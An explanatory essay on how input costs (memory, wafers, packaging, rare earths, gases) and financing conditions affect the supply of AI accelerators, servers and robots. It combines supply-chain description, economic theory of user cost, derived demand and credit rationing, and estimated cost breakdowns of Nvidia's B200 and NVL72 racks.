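# How input costs and financing conditions shape the pace of AI hardware supply

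## What AI hardware is made of and how it is paid for

AI hardware is the physical equipment that developers use to train AI models and run them for users, along with the robots that some of those models control. Its main component is the accelerator, a chip that performs AI calculations, such as a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. Large AI models need thousands of accelerators working together, so a buyer also needs servers to hold them, a network to connect them, and a data centre with power and cooling. Building all of this requires refined silicon, memory chips, copper, glass and small amounts of some unusual metals and gases, as well as a great deal of money, some of it borrowed. Higher material prices, interrupted supplies or a rise in interest rates could therefore change how much computing power AI developers have, though the size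 of that effect is mostly an empirical question.

### From silicon to data centre

The supply chain starts with polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Wafer makers melt it, grow a single large crystal and slice the crystal into discs up to 300 millimetres across. The German chemical company Wacker is the semiconductor industry's largest polysilicon supplier, according to its own analysis in its *Annual Report 2025*. According to Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), five companies meet roughly 75 per cent of world demand for wafers: Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, SK Siltron of South Korea, and Siltronic itself, of Germany.

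This is a small trade for what rests on it. The industry association SEMI (2026) put world revenue from silicon wafers at $11.4 billion in 2025, and that covers chips of every kind, including those for cars and phones. The four leading US designers of accelerators alone spent about $52 billion on chip components that year, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Its component figures are model estimates, which it works out largely from company revenues.)

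The four designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon has had help from Marvell and Alchip on its Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI's methodology. None of the four makes its own chips. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuits onto a blank wafer and cuts it into processor dies. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. "Wafer" can refer either to the blank wafers Siltronic sells or to those TSMC sells, which are covered in finished circuits and cost many times more.

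A processor die can process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips (the standard working memory of computers) placed right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in volume. The amount per accelerator has grown quickly. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on its earlier H200. Memory is now an accelerator's largest component cost.

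Advanced packaging, a separate manufacturing step, joins the dies and the memory stacks, and TSMC controls most of it too. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring that allows far more connections than a conventional package. The foundry makes the die about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships. Packaging follows about 8 weeks before shipment, when the memory must already be available, so a memory shortage takes at least two months to affect accelerator shipments.

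Assemblers then build the accelerators into servers, and increasingly into whole racks that are wired and cooled as one unit. The three big Taiwanese assemblers are Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta (DIGITIMES, *Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta to sustain trillion-dollar revenue on AI server in 2026*). Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, claims that the company builds 40 per cent of the world's AI servers and is aiming for 45 per cent as early as 2027 (Observer, *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World’s A.I. Servers*, 2026). The racks also need network switches, storage, cooling, power equipment, a building and land, none of which Epoch AI includes in its figure for chip components.

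### Networks and robots

Networking equipment moves data between accelerators, by copper over short distances and by light over longer ones. Switch chips direct the traffic. Gazettabyte's *Tomahawk 6* describes Broadcom's chip of that name as the first to handle 100 terabits a second. Inside a rack, most links are copper, and NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* reports that the "spine" linking its GPUs contains over 5,000 coaxial cables. For longer links, a plug-in module called a transceiver uses a tiny laser, often made of indium phosphide, to turn the electrical signal into light and send it down a glass fibre. Corning and Prysmian make such fibre, and Amphenol is a leading maker of the copper connections, according to *Chapter 12* of the online book The Machine Behind AI. In a conventional switch, the signal crosses 14 to 16 inches of copper before it reaches the transceiver.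 NVIDIA has cut that to under half an inch by putting the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, though this design still needs lasers and fibre. APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) calls the shift inevitable because it saves power, but notes that Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of the network company Arista, still prefers a simpler plug-in module.

A robot is mostly machinery. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary industrial robot has up to seven moving axes and a humanoid can have more than 40. A typical joint has an electric motor with permanent magnets, a reducer (a gearbox that trades speed for turning force), bearings and a position sensor, and some joints use a precision screw to turn rotation into a straight push. Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco are prominent gear makers. The strongest compact magnets contain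 neodymium, and China does most of the processing. Cameras, depth sensors and touch sensors detect the robot's surroundings. A lithium-ion battery, from a maker such as CATL, Samsung or LG, runs a present-day humanoid for two to four hours. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* usefully distinguishes parts that electric-car factories already make in bulk, such as motors and batteries, from parts with only a few specialised makers, such as precision gears, roller screws and force sensors. McKinsey sells advice to manufacturers and so has some interest in presenting bottlenecks as opportunities, but *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* also describes several of these parts as not yet in industrial-scale production.

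### Four kinds of input

The inputs in these lists differ greatly in how buyers obtain them and in what happens when demand rises. Grouping them all as "raw materials" or "critical minerals", as people often do, obscures these differences.

Copper and energy are bulk commodities with very large markets, in which AI is one customer among many. A buyer who pays the going price can normally have copper delivered, but a data centre can use only the electricity that the local grid or its own generators can supply. AI demand also affects input prices. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that American steel makers blame data centres for their higher electricity bills, while data-centre construction is driving up the price of steel.

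Industry uses gallium, germanium and helium in small quantities. Gallium goes into some specialised semiconductors, germanium into the core of optical fibre, and chipmakers use helium to cool wafers during processing. Producers mostly get them as by-products: gallium from refining alumina, germanium from zinc or coal ash, and helium from natural gas. Higher prices increase supply only slowly, because hardly anyone will refine more zinc just to get the germanium.

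Rare earths are a group of seventeen metallic elements that does not include gallium, germanium or helium. Several of them are not rare in the ground, but they are hard to separate from one another and to make into magnets. Neodymium is the main rare earth in these magnets, while dysprosium and terbium help them keep their strength when hot. In AI hardware, rare earths matter most for robot motors and much less for accelerators.

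DRAM is a manufactured product, made in factories that cost billions of dollars and take years to build, but buyers trade it much like a commodity because one maker's standard chip can replace another's. They buy it by the gigabit, at a contract price or a daily "spot" price. HBM is less interchangeable because a supplier has to qualify its stacks for a particular accelerator, but the same three companies make it, and it competes with standard DRAM for factory space. AI demand therefore also affects the prices of products with no AI accelerator in them. Horwich reports that Apple and Nintendo raised prices in 2026 and that both companies cited memory costs.

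### From the policy rate to the cost of a loan

A central bank such as the US Federal Reserve sets a policy rate, which governs the interest banks pay on overnight loans. Companies finance data centres over much longer periods, so the policy rate affects chip buyers only indirectly.

Take a five-year loan. An investor who lends to the government for five years could instead lend overnight again and again for the same period. The five-year government yield therefore tends to follow the average policy rate that investors expect over those years, plus some compensation for tying up the money, which economists call the term premium. A company pays that yield plus a credit spread, the extra that lenders want in case the company fails to repay. Roughly:

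company's borrowing cost = expected average policy rate + term premium + credit spread

The parts of a company's borrowing rate need separate treatment because they can change for different reasons. As an invented example, suppose investors expect the policy rate to average 3.5 per cent and the term premium is 0.5 points. A very safe company with a spread of 1 point pays 5 per cent, and a risky one with a spread of 5 points pays 9 per cent. If the central bank cuts its rate by a point and investors expect the cut to last, both companies' rates fall by about a point. If investors start to doubt AI revenues, the risky company's spread could rise by 3 points even with no change in the policy rate.

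The terms of a loan also affect how quickly a change in monetary policy reaches the borrower. The rate on a floating-rate loan resets every few months against a short-term benchmark, so the borrower's interest payments soon change. A company that has already sold fixed-rate bonds pays the old rate until it has to refinance them.

AI investment also affects market interest rates, which, as Horwich explains, depend on central-bank policy and wider economic pressures. He cites projections that capital spending by the five largest data-centre investors will rise from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $1 trillion by 2027, compared with total US private investment of about $5.5 trillion. On its own, that demand for funds would push rates up, though he finds that weaker investment in housing has so far offset much of it. If high rates and record chip purchases occur in the same year, the purchases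 may be part of the reason for the high rates, so the correlation doesn't show that borrowing costs have no effect on purchases.

### Who buys

Three groups buy or rent most of the hardware, and they pay for it differently. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies; Horwich's figures cover Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They pay for much of the equipment with income from their large older businesses, but they now also borrow heavily. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies that rent out AI computing power. They buy most of their chips with debt, often pledging the chips and their customers' contracts as security. AI laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the models. They rent much of their computing power from the other two groups and raise money by selling shares, so interest rates affect them mainly through the rent they pay and investors' willingness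 to buy their shares.

Suppliers need finance too. Foxconn spent about $4.9 billion on capital equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer, and its day-to-day operations used up another $3.8 billion of cash even as profits rose. An assembler has to pay for parts before its customers pay for servers, so faster growth ties up more cash. Foxconn is covering the gap partly with bonds and loans, so higher interest rates can raise server prices before the final buyer borrows anything.

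### Dearer, or unobtainable

A "supply problem" can mean that an input gets more expensive or that a buyer cannot get it at all, and the two can have very different consequences. If a gas accounts for $10 of the cost of a $10,000 product, a tenfold rise in its price adds $90 to the product's cost, less than 1 per cent. But production stops if the gas runs out and nothing can replace it.

The effect of a price rise depends on the input's share of the total cost, the pass-through (how much of the rise reaches the final buyer) and how buyers react to the higher price. These measures don't help much when an input is unavailable. The useful evidence then is shipments, delivery delays, stocks, idle factories, and how long it takes to qualify a substitute or a second supplier. Prices can even mislead, because a supplier with long-term contracts may ration its customers while the contract price barely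 moves, and an export ban can cut off one country's buyers while buyers elsewhere still pay the usual price.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big designers of AI accelerators took only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced processor dies but over 90 per cent of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value. Most dies went to other buyers, so the four could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. Buying all the HBM that went to others would have given them only about a ninth more. They could still outbid one another for HBM, but a larger total had to wait for new factories. Epoch AI notes that customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, and even for the lithography machines that go in them. A component that can't be bought this year at any price can therefore often be secured for later, perhaps in two years, with a large payment in advance.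 Epoch AI also expects dies to become a more serious bottleneck as AI takes a larger share of the newest production lines.

Supply was still tight in late 2026. Liu warned on 12 November that chips, memory and some key components were in short supply and that he expected demand to keep exceeding supply in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026). Sellers have reasons to talk up demand, so order books are somewhat firmer evidence. Observer puts the server maker Dell's backlog of AI orders at $132.3 billion, though a backlog also grows when customers book further ahead.

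Credit, too, can be either expensive or unavailable. A neocloud that has to pay two percentage points more in interest may still build its data centre if it expects enough revenue, but one that finds no lender can't. Yields and spreads cover only the loans that lenders agreed to make, so evidence of refused loans has to come from cancelled projects, failed debt sales and the accounts of individual borrowers.

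## What economic theory predicts when inputs or borrowing cost more

Economists use the user cost of capital, the yearly cost of owning a piece of equipment, to measure the combined effect of a chip's price and the interest rate on the loan that pays for it. Dale Jorgenson (1967) derived this measure in *The Theory of Investment Behavior* by asking how much equipment a firm should hold to maximise its present value, which is the value today of its future receipts minus its future spending.

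### The yearly cost of owning equipment

Jorgenson's formula is:

c = q(r + δ) − q̇

Here c is the yearly cost of one unit of equipment and q is its purchase price. The interest rate, r, is what the firm pays to borrow, or what it gives up by spending its own cash. Delta (δ) is the share of the equipment that wears out each year, and q̇ is the yearly change in the equipment's price. If that price is falling, q̇ is negative, and subtracting it raises c.

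*The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, a short teaching note, explains the reasoning with the example of an investor who can either leave money in the bank at interest rate r or buy a machine, rent it out for a year and resell it. The two choices are equally attractive only if the rent covers the lost interest, the wear and any fall in the resale price. A firm that uses its own machine bears the same cost, though it pays no rent.

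In 1967 Robert Hall and Jorgenson added taxes. With steady equipment prices, their version is c = q(r + δ)(1 − ζ)/(1 − τ), where τ is the corporate tax rate and ζ is the share of the purchase price that the government returns as a tax credit. A 10 per cent credit lowers the user cost by 10 per cent. In this version, which has no deduction for depreciation or interest payments, taxes don't change the percentage effect of a rise in interest rates on the user cost.

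The firm keeps adding equipment until the last unit earns just enough to cover c. In the teaching note's model, a 1 per cent rise in c lowers the amount of equipment a firm wants by about 1 per cent, for a given level of output. This one-for-one response follows from the model's assumed production function, so it isn't evidence of how strongly real firms respond.

Jorgenson stressed that the interest rate and the equipment price affect investment only through the user cost, so a change in one can be expressed as an equivalent change in the other. In an invented example, a chip costs $30,000, the interest rate is 5 per cent, wear is 10 per cent a year and the chip's price falls by 20 per cent a year as better chips arrive. The yearly user cost is 35 per cent of $30,000, or $10,500. Raising the interest rate to 8 per cent increases the user cost by 8.6 per cent, to $11,400. A lasting 8.6 per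 cent rise in the chip's price would have the same effect.

### Why interest matters less for chips than for buildings

Most of the chip's user cost in that example is loss of value, so three extra points of interest make little difference. A building that loses only 5 per cent of its value a year has a user cost of 10 per cent of its price, and the same three points raise that cost by 30 per cent.

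A loan with level yearly payments gives a similar answer. The payment on a loan of P over n years is P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). For $1 million of each asset, with a loan that runs for the asset's whole life, the yearly payments are:

| Asset | At 5 per cent | At 8 per cent | At 16 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that last five years | $231,000 | $250,000 | $305,000 |
| A building that lasts twenty years | $80,000 | $102,000 | $169,000 |

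Raising the interest rate from 5 to 8 per cent increases the payment on the chips by about 8 per cent and the payment on the building by about 27 per cent. At 16 per cent, a rate that would normally suggest a borrower in trouble, the chip payment is only about 32 per cent higher than at 5 per cent, while the building payment has more than doubled. The building payment rises more because that loan takes longer to repay. At 5 per cent, interest makes up about 38 per cent of everything the building's owner pays, compared with about 13 per cent for the chip buyer.

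Some analysts doubt that AI chips stay useful for five years. If they last only two, each year of computing costs far more because the owner has less time to recover the price. But a rise in the interest rate from 5 to 8 per cent then adds only about 4 per cent to the annual payment.

Higher interest rates can still reduce chip purchases indirectly, because chips need buildings and power stations, and future chips need new factories. These facilities last long enough for interest to be a large part of their cost.

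Because of the q̇ term, the effect of a price rise also depends on how long buyers expect it to last. Suppose a memory shortage adds 10 per cent to the price of the $30,000 chip. If the rise is permanent, the user cost also rises by 10 per cent, to $11,550. If buyers expect the price to return to its old path within a year, someone who buys now pays $33,000 for a chip that will sell new for $24,000 next year, and the user cost for that year rises by about a third, to $13,950. A shortage that buyers expect to end soon should therefore postpone more purchases than a permanent price rise of the same size, though an AI company that would lose customers by waiting may buy anyway.

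### From the stock of equipment to yearly purchases

User cost determines how much equipment a firm wants to own. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo objected that the theory could not predict how much the firm buys in a given year, because a firm that wants ten more machines might buy them in a week or over a decade. Jorgenson replied that a purchase rate does follow if the firm continuously keeps its stock at the desired level. That assumption is hard to reconcile with two-year waits for factories and grid connections.

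A single rise in costs can sharply reduce one year's chip orders and still have almost no effect on the long-run growth rate of the total stock of chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company owns 100 chips, replaces 10 per cent of them each year and wants its total to grow by 50 per cent a year. It would normally buy 60 chips this year. If a higher user cost makes it want 8 per cent fewer chips than it otherwise would, it aims for 138 instead of 150 and buys 48, a drop of 20 per cent. The following year it buys 83 instead of 90. Its total is then growing by 50 per cent again but stays 8 per cent below its old path, a delay of about two and a half months.

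Purchases may also respond late. Hall argued that most of a year's investment follows from irrevocable decisions made in earlier years, so a change in how financially attractive investment is can affect only a small fraction of that year's total. A related idea, "putty-clay", holds that a firm can choose its mix of labour and machinery before it buys the equipment but not afterwards. Hall found the evidence on this much more ambiguous.

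### How an input's price reaches the final buyer

Manufacturers buy neodymium and high-bandwidth memory to make other products, so demand for these inputs depends on demand for those products. Alfred Marshall called this derived demand in *Principles of Economics* (1890). His example was the plasterers who work on new houses. Plastering is a small part of the cost of a house, so even a 50 per cent rise in plasterers' wages adds very little to the total and hardly reduces building.

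If producers pass on the whole of a cost increase and keep using the same mix of inputs, the arithmetic is simple:

percentage rise in product price = input's share of cost × percentage rise in input price

If a component accounts for 20 per cent of a server's cost and its price rises by 50 per cent, the server becomes 10 per cent more expensive. The increase will be smaller for producers who can switch to a cheaper alternative. This assumes that producers can still buy as much of the component as they are willing to pay for.

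Marshall also gave four conditions under which a reduced supply of an input would drive its price up sharply: the input has no good substitute, buyers of the final product won't easily go without it, the input is a small part of total cost, and suppliers of the other inputs will accept much less when production falls. A small cost share protects the product's buyers when the input's price rises, but it also lets that price go extremely high in a shortage.

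He also put a limit on that price. Producers can offer at most the final product's price minus the cost of its other inputs. In the earlier example, the gas makes up $10 of the cost of a $10,000 product. If a shortage of the gas cuts production until buyers bid the product up to $12,000, the other inputs still cost $9,990, so producers could pay up to $2,010 for the gas, about 200 times its usual price. Paying that much is rational for a producer that would otherwise have nothing to sell.

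The British economist John Hicks later turned Marshall's rules into a formula in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). When the other inputs are available at constant prices, it reduces to:

elasticity of demand for the input = s × η + (1 − s) × σ

In this formula, s is the input's share of cost, η (eta) measures how readily buyers give up the final product when its price rises, and σ (sigma) measures how readily producers substitute other inputs. If s is 1 per cent, η is 1 and σ is 0, a 10 per cent rise in the input's price reduces the amount producers use by only 0.1 per cent. Hicks also qualified Marshall's condition about small cost shares, which holds only where buyers can switch away from the final product more easily than producers can switch away from the input.

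Marshall noted that several industries often compete for the same input, and that the one willing to pay most can take supplies from the others. AI companies can still do this with processor dies, but hardly any longer with high-bandwidth memory. He also thought that when goods are produced together, as wheat and straw are, producers can nearly always change the proportions to some extent. Gallium and germanium are by-products, so a refinery that throws its gallium away could start extracting it if the price rose enough, although building the equipment would take time.

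### When an essential input runs out

Marshall's simplest case of inputs that cannot replace one another is a knife, which needs one blade and one handle. With 100 blades and 90 handles, a cutler can make 90 knives, however cheap handles normally are. Economists call this fixed proportions:

output = the smaller of (blades available, handles available)

A cutler who is short of handles can't make more knives by buying ten more blades. A lower interest rate wouldn't help the cutler either, unless it helped someone make more handles. An accelerator is much the same, since it needs a processor die, a set number of memory stacks and a place on a packaging line.

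Few inputs are quite as rigid as knife handles. Engineers may find a way to use less of a gas or recycle it, or they may redesign the product. A standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (σ again) can show how much this matters. The figures below are calculations for an input that normally accounts for 1 per cent of cost, with all other inputs unchanged:

| Ease of substitution (σ) | Output lost if supply falls 10% | If supply falls 50% | If supply falls 90% |
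|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 3% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 18% | 83% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10% | 50% | 90% |

In every row but the last, the cost share is a good guide to the effect of a small loss of supply. It can be far off for a large loss, whose effect depends almost entirely on σ. σ is hard to know in advance because nobody has had to do without the input before, and it tends to rise over time as engineers test alternatives.

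Baqaee and Farhi (2019) studied the same problem for whole economies in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. They showed that a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978 is only an approximation for small shocks. Under the theorem, a 1 per cent fall in one producer's productivity in an efficient economy lowers total productivity by 1 per cent times that producer's sales as a share of GDP. Walmart and American electricity generation each have sales of roughly 3 per cent of GDP, according to EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, so the theorem implies that equal shocks to the two would do the same damage, which most people would find hard to believe.

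Baqaee and Farhi's correction accounts for changes in an input's share of spending. When an input is scarce and hard to replace, its price rises by more than its quantity falls, so buyers spend a larger part of their money on it and each further loss does more harm. The corrected estimate therefore uses roughly the average of the input's share before and after the shock. If an input goes from 2 to 8 per cent of all spending as its producers become 10 per cent less productive, the simple rule, which uses only the initial share, gives a loss of 0.2 per cent, and the corrected one gives 0.5 per cent. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, the correction almost tripled their estimate of the loss of world output. In their model of many industries, a large shock to oil and gas also did significantly more damage than one to retail trade, which is a bigger industry.

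These estimates come from a model of national and world output, in which workers and equipment can move between industries to some extent. The model assumes competitive markets where prices rise until nobody is waiting to buy. A single industry that depends on one qualified supplier has fewer ways to adjust, so the lower rows of the table may describe its first few months of adjustment better than any economy-wide estimate.

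### Sellers with wide margins and waiting lists

In a competitive industry, price stays close to cost, so a lasting rise in cost must either raise prices or drive some producers out. The AI chip market is different because Nvidia earns a wide margin on each accelerator and has often had more orders than it could fill.

Suppose a seller's chips cost $10,000 each to make. At a price of $30,000 it gets 100,000 orders, and each $1,000 increase in price reduces orders by 5,000. If the seller can make as many chips as it likes, $30,000 is its most profitable price. If the cost per chip rises by $2,000, the most profitable price becomes $31,000, and the seller sells 95,000 chips. It passes on half the cost increase and sells 5 per cent fewer chips.

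Now suppose a memory shortage limits the seller to 80,000 chips. It still has 100,000 orders at $30,000, so 20,000 of them have to wait. The same $2,000 cost increase no longer affects output, because the seller would still want to make 95,000 chips but can make only 80,000. It would choose to make fewer than 80,000 only if its costs rose above $18,000 a chip, 80 per cent more than at the start. It might raise its price, but it could have done that before its costs rose, since 80,000 buyers would have paid $34,000. Perhaps it was holding the price down to keep customers loyal, and would use the higher cost to justify an increase.

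Marshall noticed something similar among builders, whose earnings "generally act as a buffer" when one kind of labour becomes scarce. He added that the builders eventually shift much of the loss to others by dismissing some workers and cutting the wages of the rest. A chip seller could likewise press its other suppliers for lower prices or spend less on its next design. But the memory makers gain what the seller loses, which gives them more money and more reason to build factories. Companies with thin margins, such as server assemblers, can absorb much less of a cost increase.

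### Borrowers whom lenders refuse

The user-cost formula assumes that anyone willing to pay the interest rate can borrow. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, explained why a lender may turn down a borrower who offers to pay a higher rate. Higher rates drive away cautious borrowers first, leaving applicants who accept expensive loans because they think they may never repay them. They can also lead borrowers to put the money into riskier projects.

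Another example with invented numbers shows the second effect. A company borrows $100 million and can choose between two projects, with nothing for the lender to seize if the project fails. The safe project has a 95 per cent chance of producing $130 million, and the risky one has a 60 per cent chance of producing $140 million. At 12 per cent interest, the company owes $112 million. Its expected profit is $17.1 million from the safe project and $16.8 million from the risky one, so it picks the safe one, and the lender's expected repayment is $106.4 million. At 14 per cent, the expected profits are $15.2 million and $15.6 million, so the company switches to the risky project and the lender's expected repayment falls to $68.4 million. A lender that understands this will refuse an offer of 14 per cent, even if applicants are queuing to borrow at 12 per cent.

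Asking for more collateral, meaning assets the lender can seize, doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Stiglitz and Weiss pointed out that the borrowers with the most to pledge may have become rich by taking risks, and may take more. Chips are also weak collateral because they lose value quickly, and because borrowers are most likely to default when demand for AI computing is low, which is when the chips would sell for least.

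Stiglitz and Weiss also described groups of borrowers who can't get a loan at any interest rate. A bank lends to a group only if its best expected return from that group covers the bank's cost of funds. When that cost rises, a group that barely qualified can lose all access to loans, while safer borrowers pay only a little more. Monetary policy then changes investment through the amount of credit available, and the interest rate on the remaining loans may not change.

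Stiglitz and Weiss claimed only that credit rationing may happen under plausible assumptions. Other economists later showed that it disappears from their 1981 model if firms can sell shares instead of borrowing. Stiglitz acknowledged this in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing in Markets* (1995), but also cited models in which investors ration share purchases. It is therefore unclear whether AI companies would face rationing. Many can sell shares while investors are enthusiastic, but when enthusiasm fades they may find it hard to sell shares and borrow at the same time. A lender also has less to fear from hidden risks if a rich customer has already signed a contract to rent the chips.

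### Predictions and conflicts

The user-cost theory predicts that when interest rates rise, companies will cut back on buildings and power plants more than on chips, with a delay. It also predicts some fall in chip orders, but the seller with the waiting list would keep shipping the same number. In the invented examples, raising the interest rate from 5 to 8 per cent has the same effect as adding about $2,600 to the chip's price. Orders would fall from 100,000 to about 87,000, but the factory would still ship 80,000. Steady shipments after a rate rise therefore don't prove that buyers ignore interest rates. Shorter waiting lists, quicker deliveries or lower rents for computing power would suggest that demand had weakened even though shipments hadn't fallen.

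When the supply of an input is disrupted, the cost-share rule predicts that the product will become slightly more expensive and output will barely change. Fixed proportions predict that output will fall by the same percentage as the input's supply once stocks run out. Prices alone can't show which prediction is right, because the price of an input that starts as a tiny share of costs can rise 200-fold in either case. Stocks of the other parts are more informative. If memory is the binding constraint, finished dies should pile up, and their makers should have trouble raising prices. If AI companies are instead outbidding other buyers for memory, accelerator shipments should hold up while phone and PC makers run short of it.

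Theories of credit disagree about which borrowers cut back when credit tightens. If borrowing only becomes more expensive, most borrowers should pay more and cut back gradually. If lenders ration credit, some companies should lose access altogether, while similar companies, or those with their own cash, continue at nearly the same pace. A fall in lending is consistent with both theories, and also with borrowers simply wanting fewer loans. The best evidence for rationing would be companies that offered to pay more and still couldn't get a loan.

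Over longer periods, a single increase in costs should delay growth without changing its rate, as in the example of the company that wanted 50 per cent more chips each year. Growth stays slower if costs keep rising, or if one essential input can't expand as fast as the rest. If inputs must be used in fixed proportions, output can grow no faster than the slowest-growing input once that input limits production. Baqaee and Farhi found a milder form of this effect in the United States. They calculated that industries with slow productivity growth and few substitutes took a rising share of spending, which cut the country's total productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

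## Cost breakdowns of chips, networking equipment and robots

Manufacturers rarely publish how much each input adds to the cost of their hardware, so outside analysts estimate the shares from company accounts, reported prices and products they have taken apart. These estimates are good enough to distinguish an input that makes up half of a product's cost from one that makes up a thousandth, but they are much less reliable for exact amounts. For example, published prices for the same rack of Nvidia chips differ by more than half.

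### What goes into an Nvidia B200

One of the fuller public estimates is Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The B200 is an accelerator from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and its estimated cost divides as follows (the last row is what remains of the total):

| Part | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
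| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | about $1,000 | 16% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% |

Nvidia and its suppliers keep several of the necessary numbers secret, so Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, adds up the cost of a chip, and repeats this many times to find a typical total and its spread. For the dies, Epoch AI assumed that TSMC charges $17,000 for a finished wafer and that between 40 and 70 per cent of the dies work, with 60 per cent most likely. Rough arithmetic gives nearly the same die cost as the simulation. About 65 dies of the B200's size fit on a wafer, so each costs about $260. If 57 per cent of them work, the average under Epoch AI's assumptions, a good die costs about $460 and the two in a B200 cost about $920.

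The memory figure is 192 gigabytes multiplied by a price of $14 to $17 per gigabyte. The packaging figure is less certain because nobody outside Nvidia and TSMC knows what Nvidia pays for packaging. Epoch AI estimated how much of TSMC's total advanced packaging revenue came from Nvidia, then divided that amount by the number of Blackwell chips.

The cost of failed packages is the least certain item, with a range of $420 to $1,700. When a finished package fails its test, Nvidia can't recover the dies or memory inside. Epoch AI assumed that between 65 and 95 per cent of packages pass. These failures also magnify any rise in memory prices. If 80 per cent pass, Nvidia buys 1.25 sets of memory for every chip it sells, so doubling the memory price adds about $3,600 to the cost of a B200, compared with $2,900 if every package passed.

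At reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000, the estimate implies a gross margin (the share of the price left after manufacturing costs) of around 80 per cent. That margin also has to cover research, chip design and software, which the $6,400 excludes. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin has been about 73 per cent. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's actual margin on Blackwell is also below 80 per cent, because Nvidia sells most of the chips in servers and racks that include lower-margin parts.

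With a margin that wide, the cost breakdown is a poor guide to what buyers would pay if memory prices rose. If memory prices doubled, a B200 that sells for $35,000 would cost Nvidia $3,600 more to make. If Nvidia absorbed the increase, the buyer would pay the same price and the margin would fall from 82 to 71 per cent. If Nvidia added $3,600 to the price, the buyer would pay 10 per cent more. If it kept the same percentage margin, the price would rise by 56 per cent, to almost $55,000.

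### Memory's growing share

Epoch AI later made similar estimates for the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and weighted them by the number of each chip produced. The ranges in brackets show how far each share moves if only that component's cost is uncertain:

| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Advanced packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
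| Processor dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

Epoch AI also gives wider ranges for memory, 42 to 62 per cent at the start and 54 to 73 per cent at the end. These overlap, so the share could just possibly have stayed flat. That seems unlikely, because memory would have to have cost much more than estimated in 2024 and much less in 2025, while the estimates for every other component were wrong in the opposite direction.

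The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to about $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for some $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI attributes memory's larger share to the greater amount of memory in each new chip. The spending figures are therefore poor evidence about memory prices, though these have also risen.

One outside check supports the cost model. In April 2025, new American export restrictions left Nvidia with unsold H20s, a chip it had designed for China, and the company wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Accountants value inventory at its manufacturing cost, so Epoch AI divided the write-off by its own estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, in line with separate reports of the number left unsold. This tests only the total cost of one chip, so the model could still have the wrong split between memory and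 packaging.

### From the chip to the rack

Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs), and the version with Blackwell Ultra chips is called the GB300. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) puts the price of a GB300 rack at just under $5 million, based on actual purchase orders slightly altered to hide the buyer. The 72 accelerators account for about $3.4 million of that. Nvidia's own products, including the switches that connect the accelerators, make up over 92 per cent of the rack's value, and the rest is power shelves, steel, cabling, cooling plates and assembly.

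These were small orders, and Data Gravity expects the largest customers to pay less. That may explain part of the gap between its figure and the roughly $4 million in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Other press estimates are as high as $6.5 million. The disagreement matters less for minor parts. Tom's Hardware reports that the bank Morgan Stanley puts the rack's cooling components at $49,860, about 1 per cent of any of these totals.

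Morgan Stanley estimates that the next rack, built around Nvidia's Rubin accelerator, will cost $7.8 million, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. The accelerators cost $55,000 each, or about $4 million in total, and the CPUs add $180,000. Memory costs about $2 million, or 26 per cent of the total, compared with 9 per cent in the Blackwell rack. The remaining $1.7 million or so covers switches, network chips, circuit boards, power and cooling. Morgan Stanley calls this a bill of materials, but it uses the prices a buyer pays, so the $55,000 for an accelerator includes Nvidia's profit.

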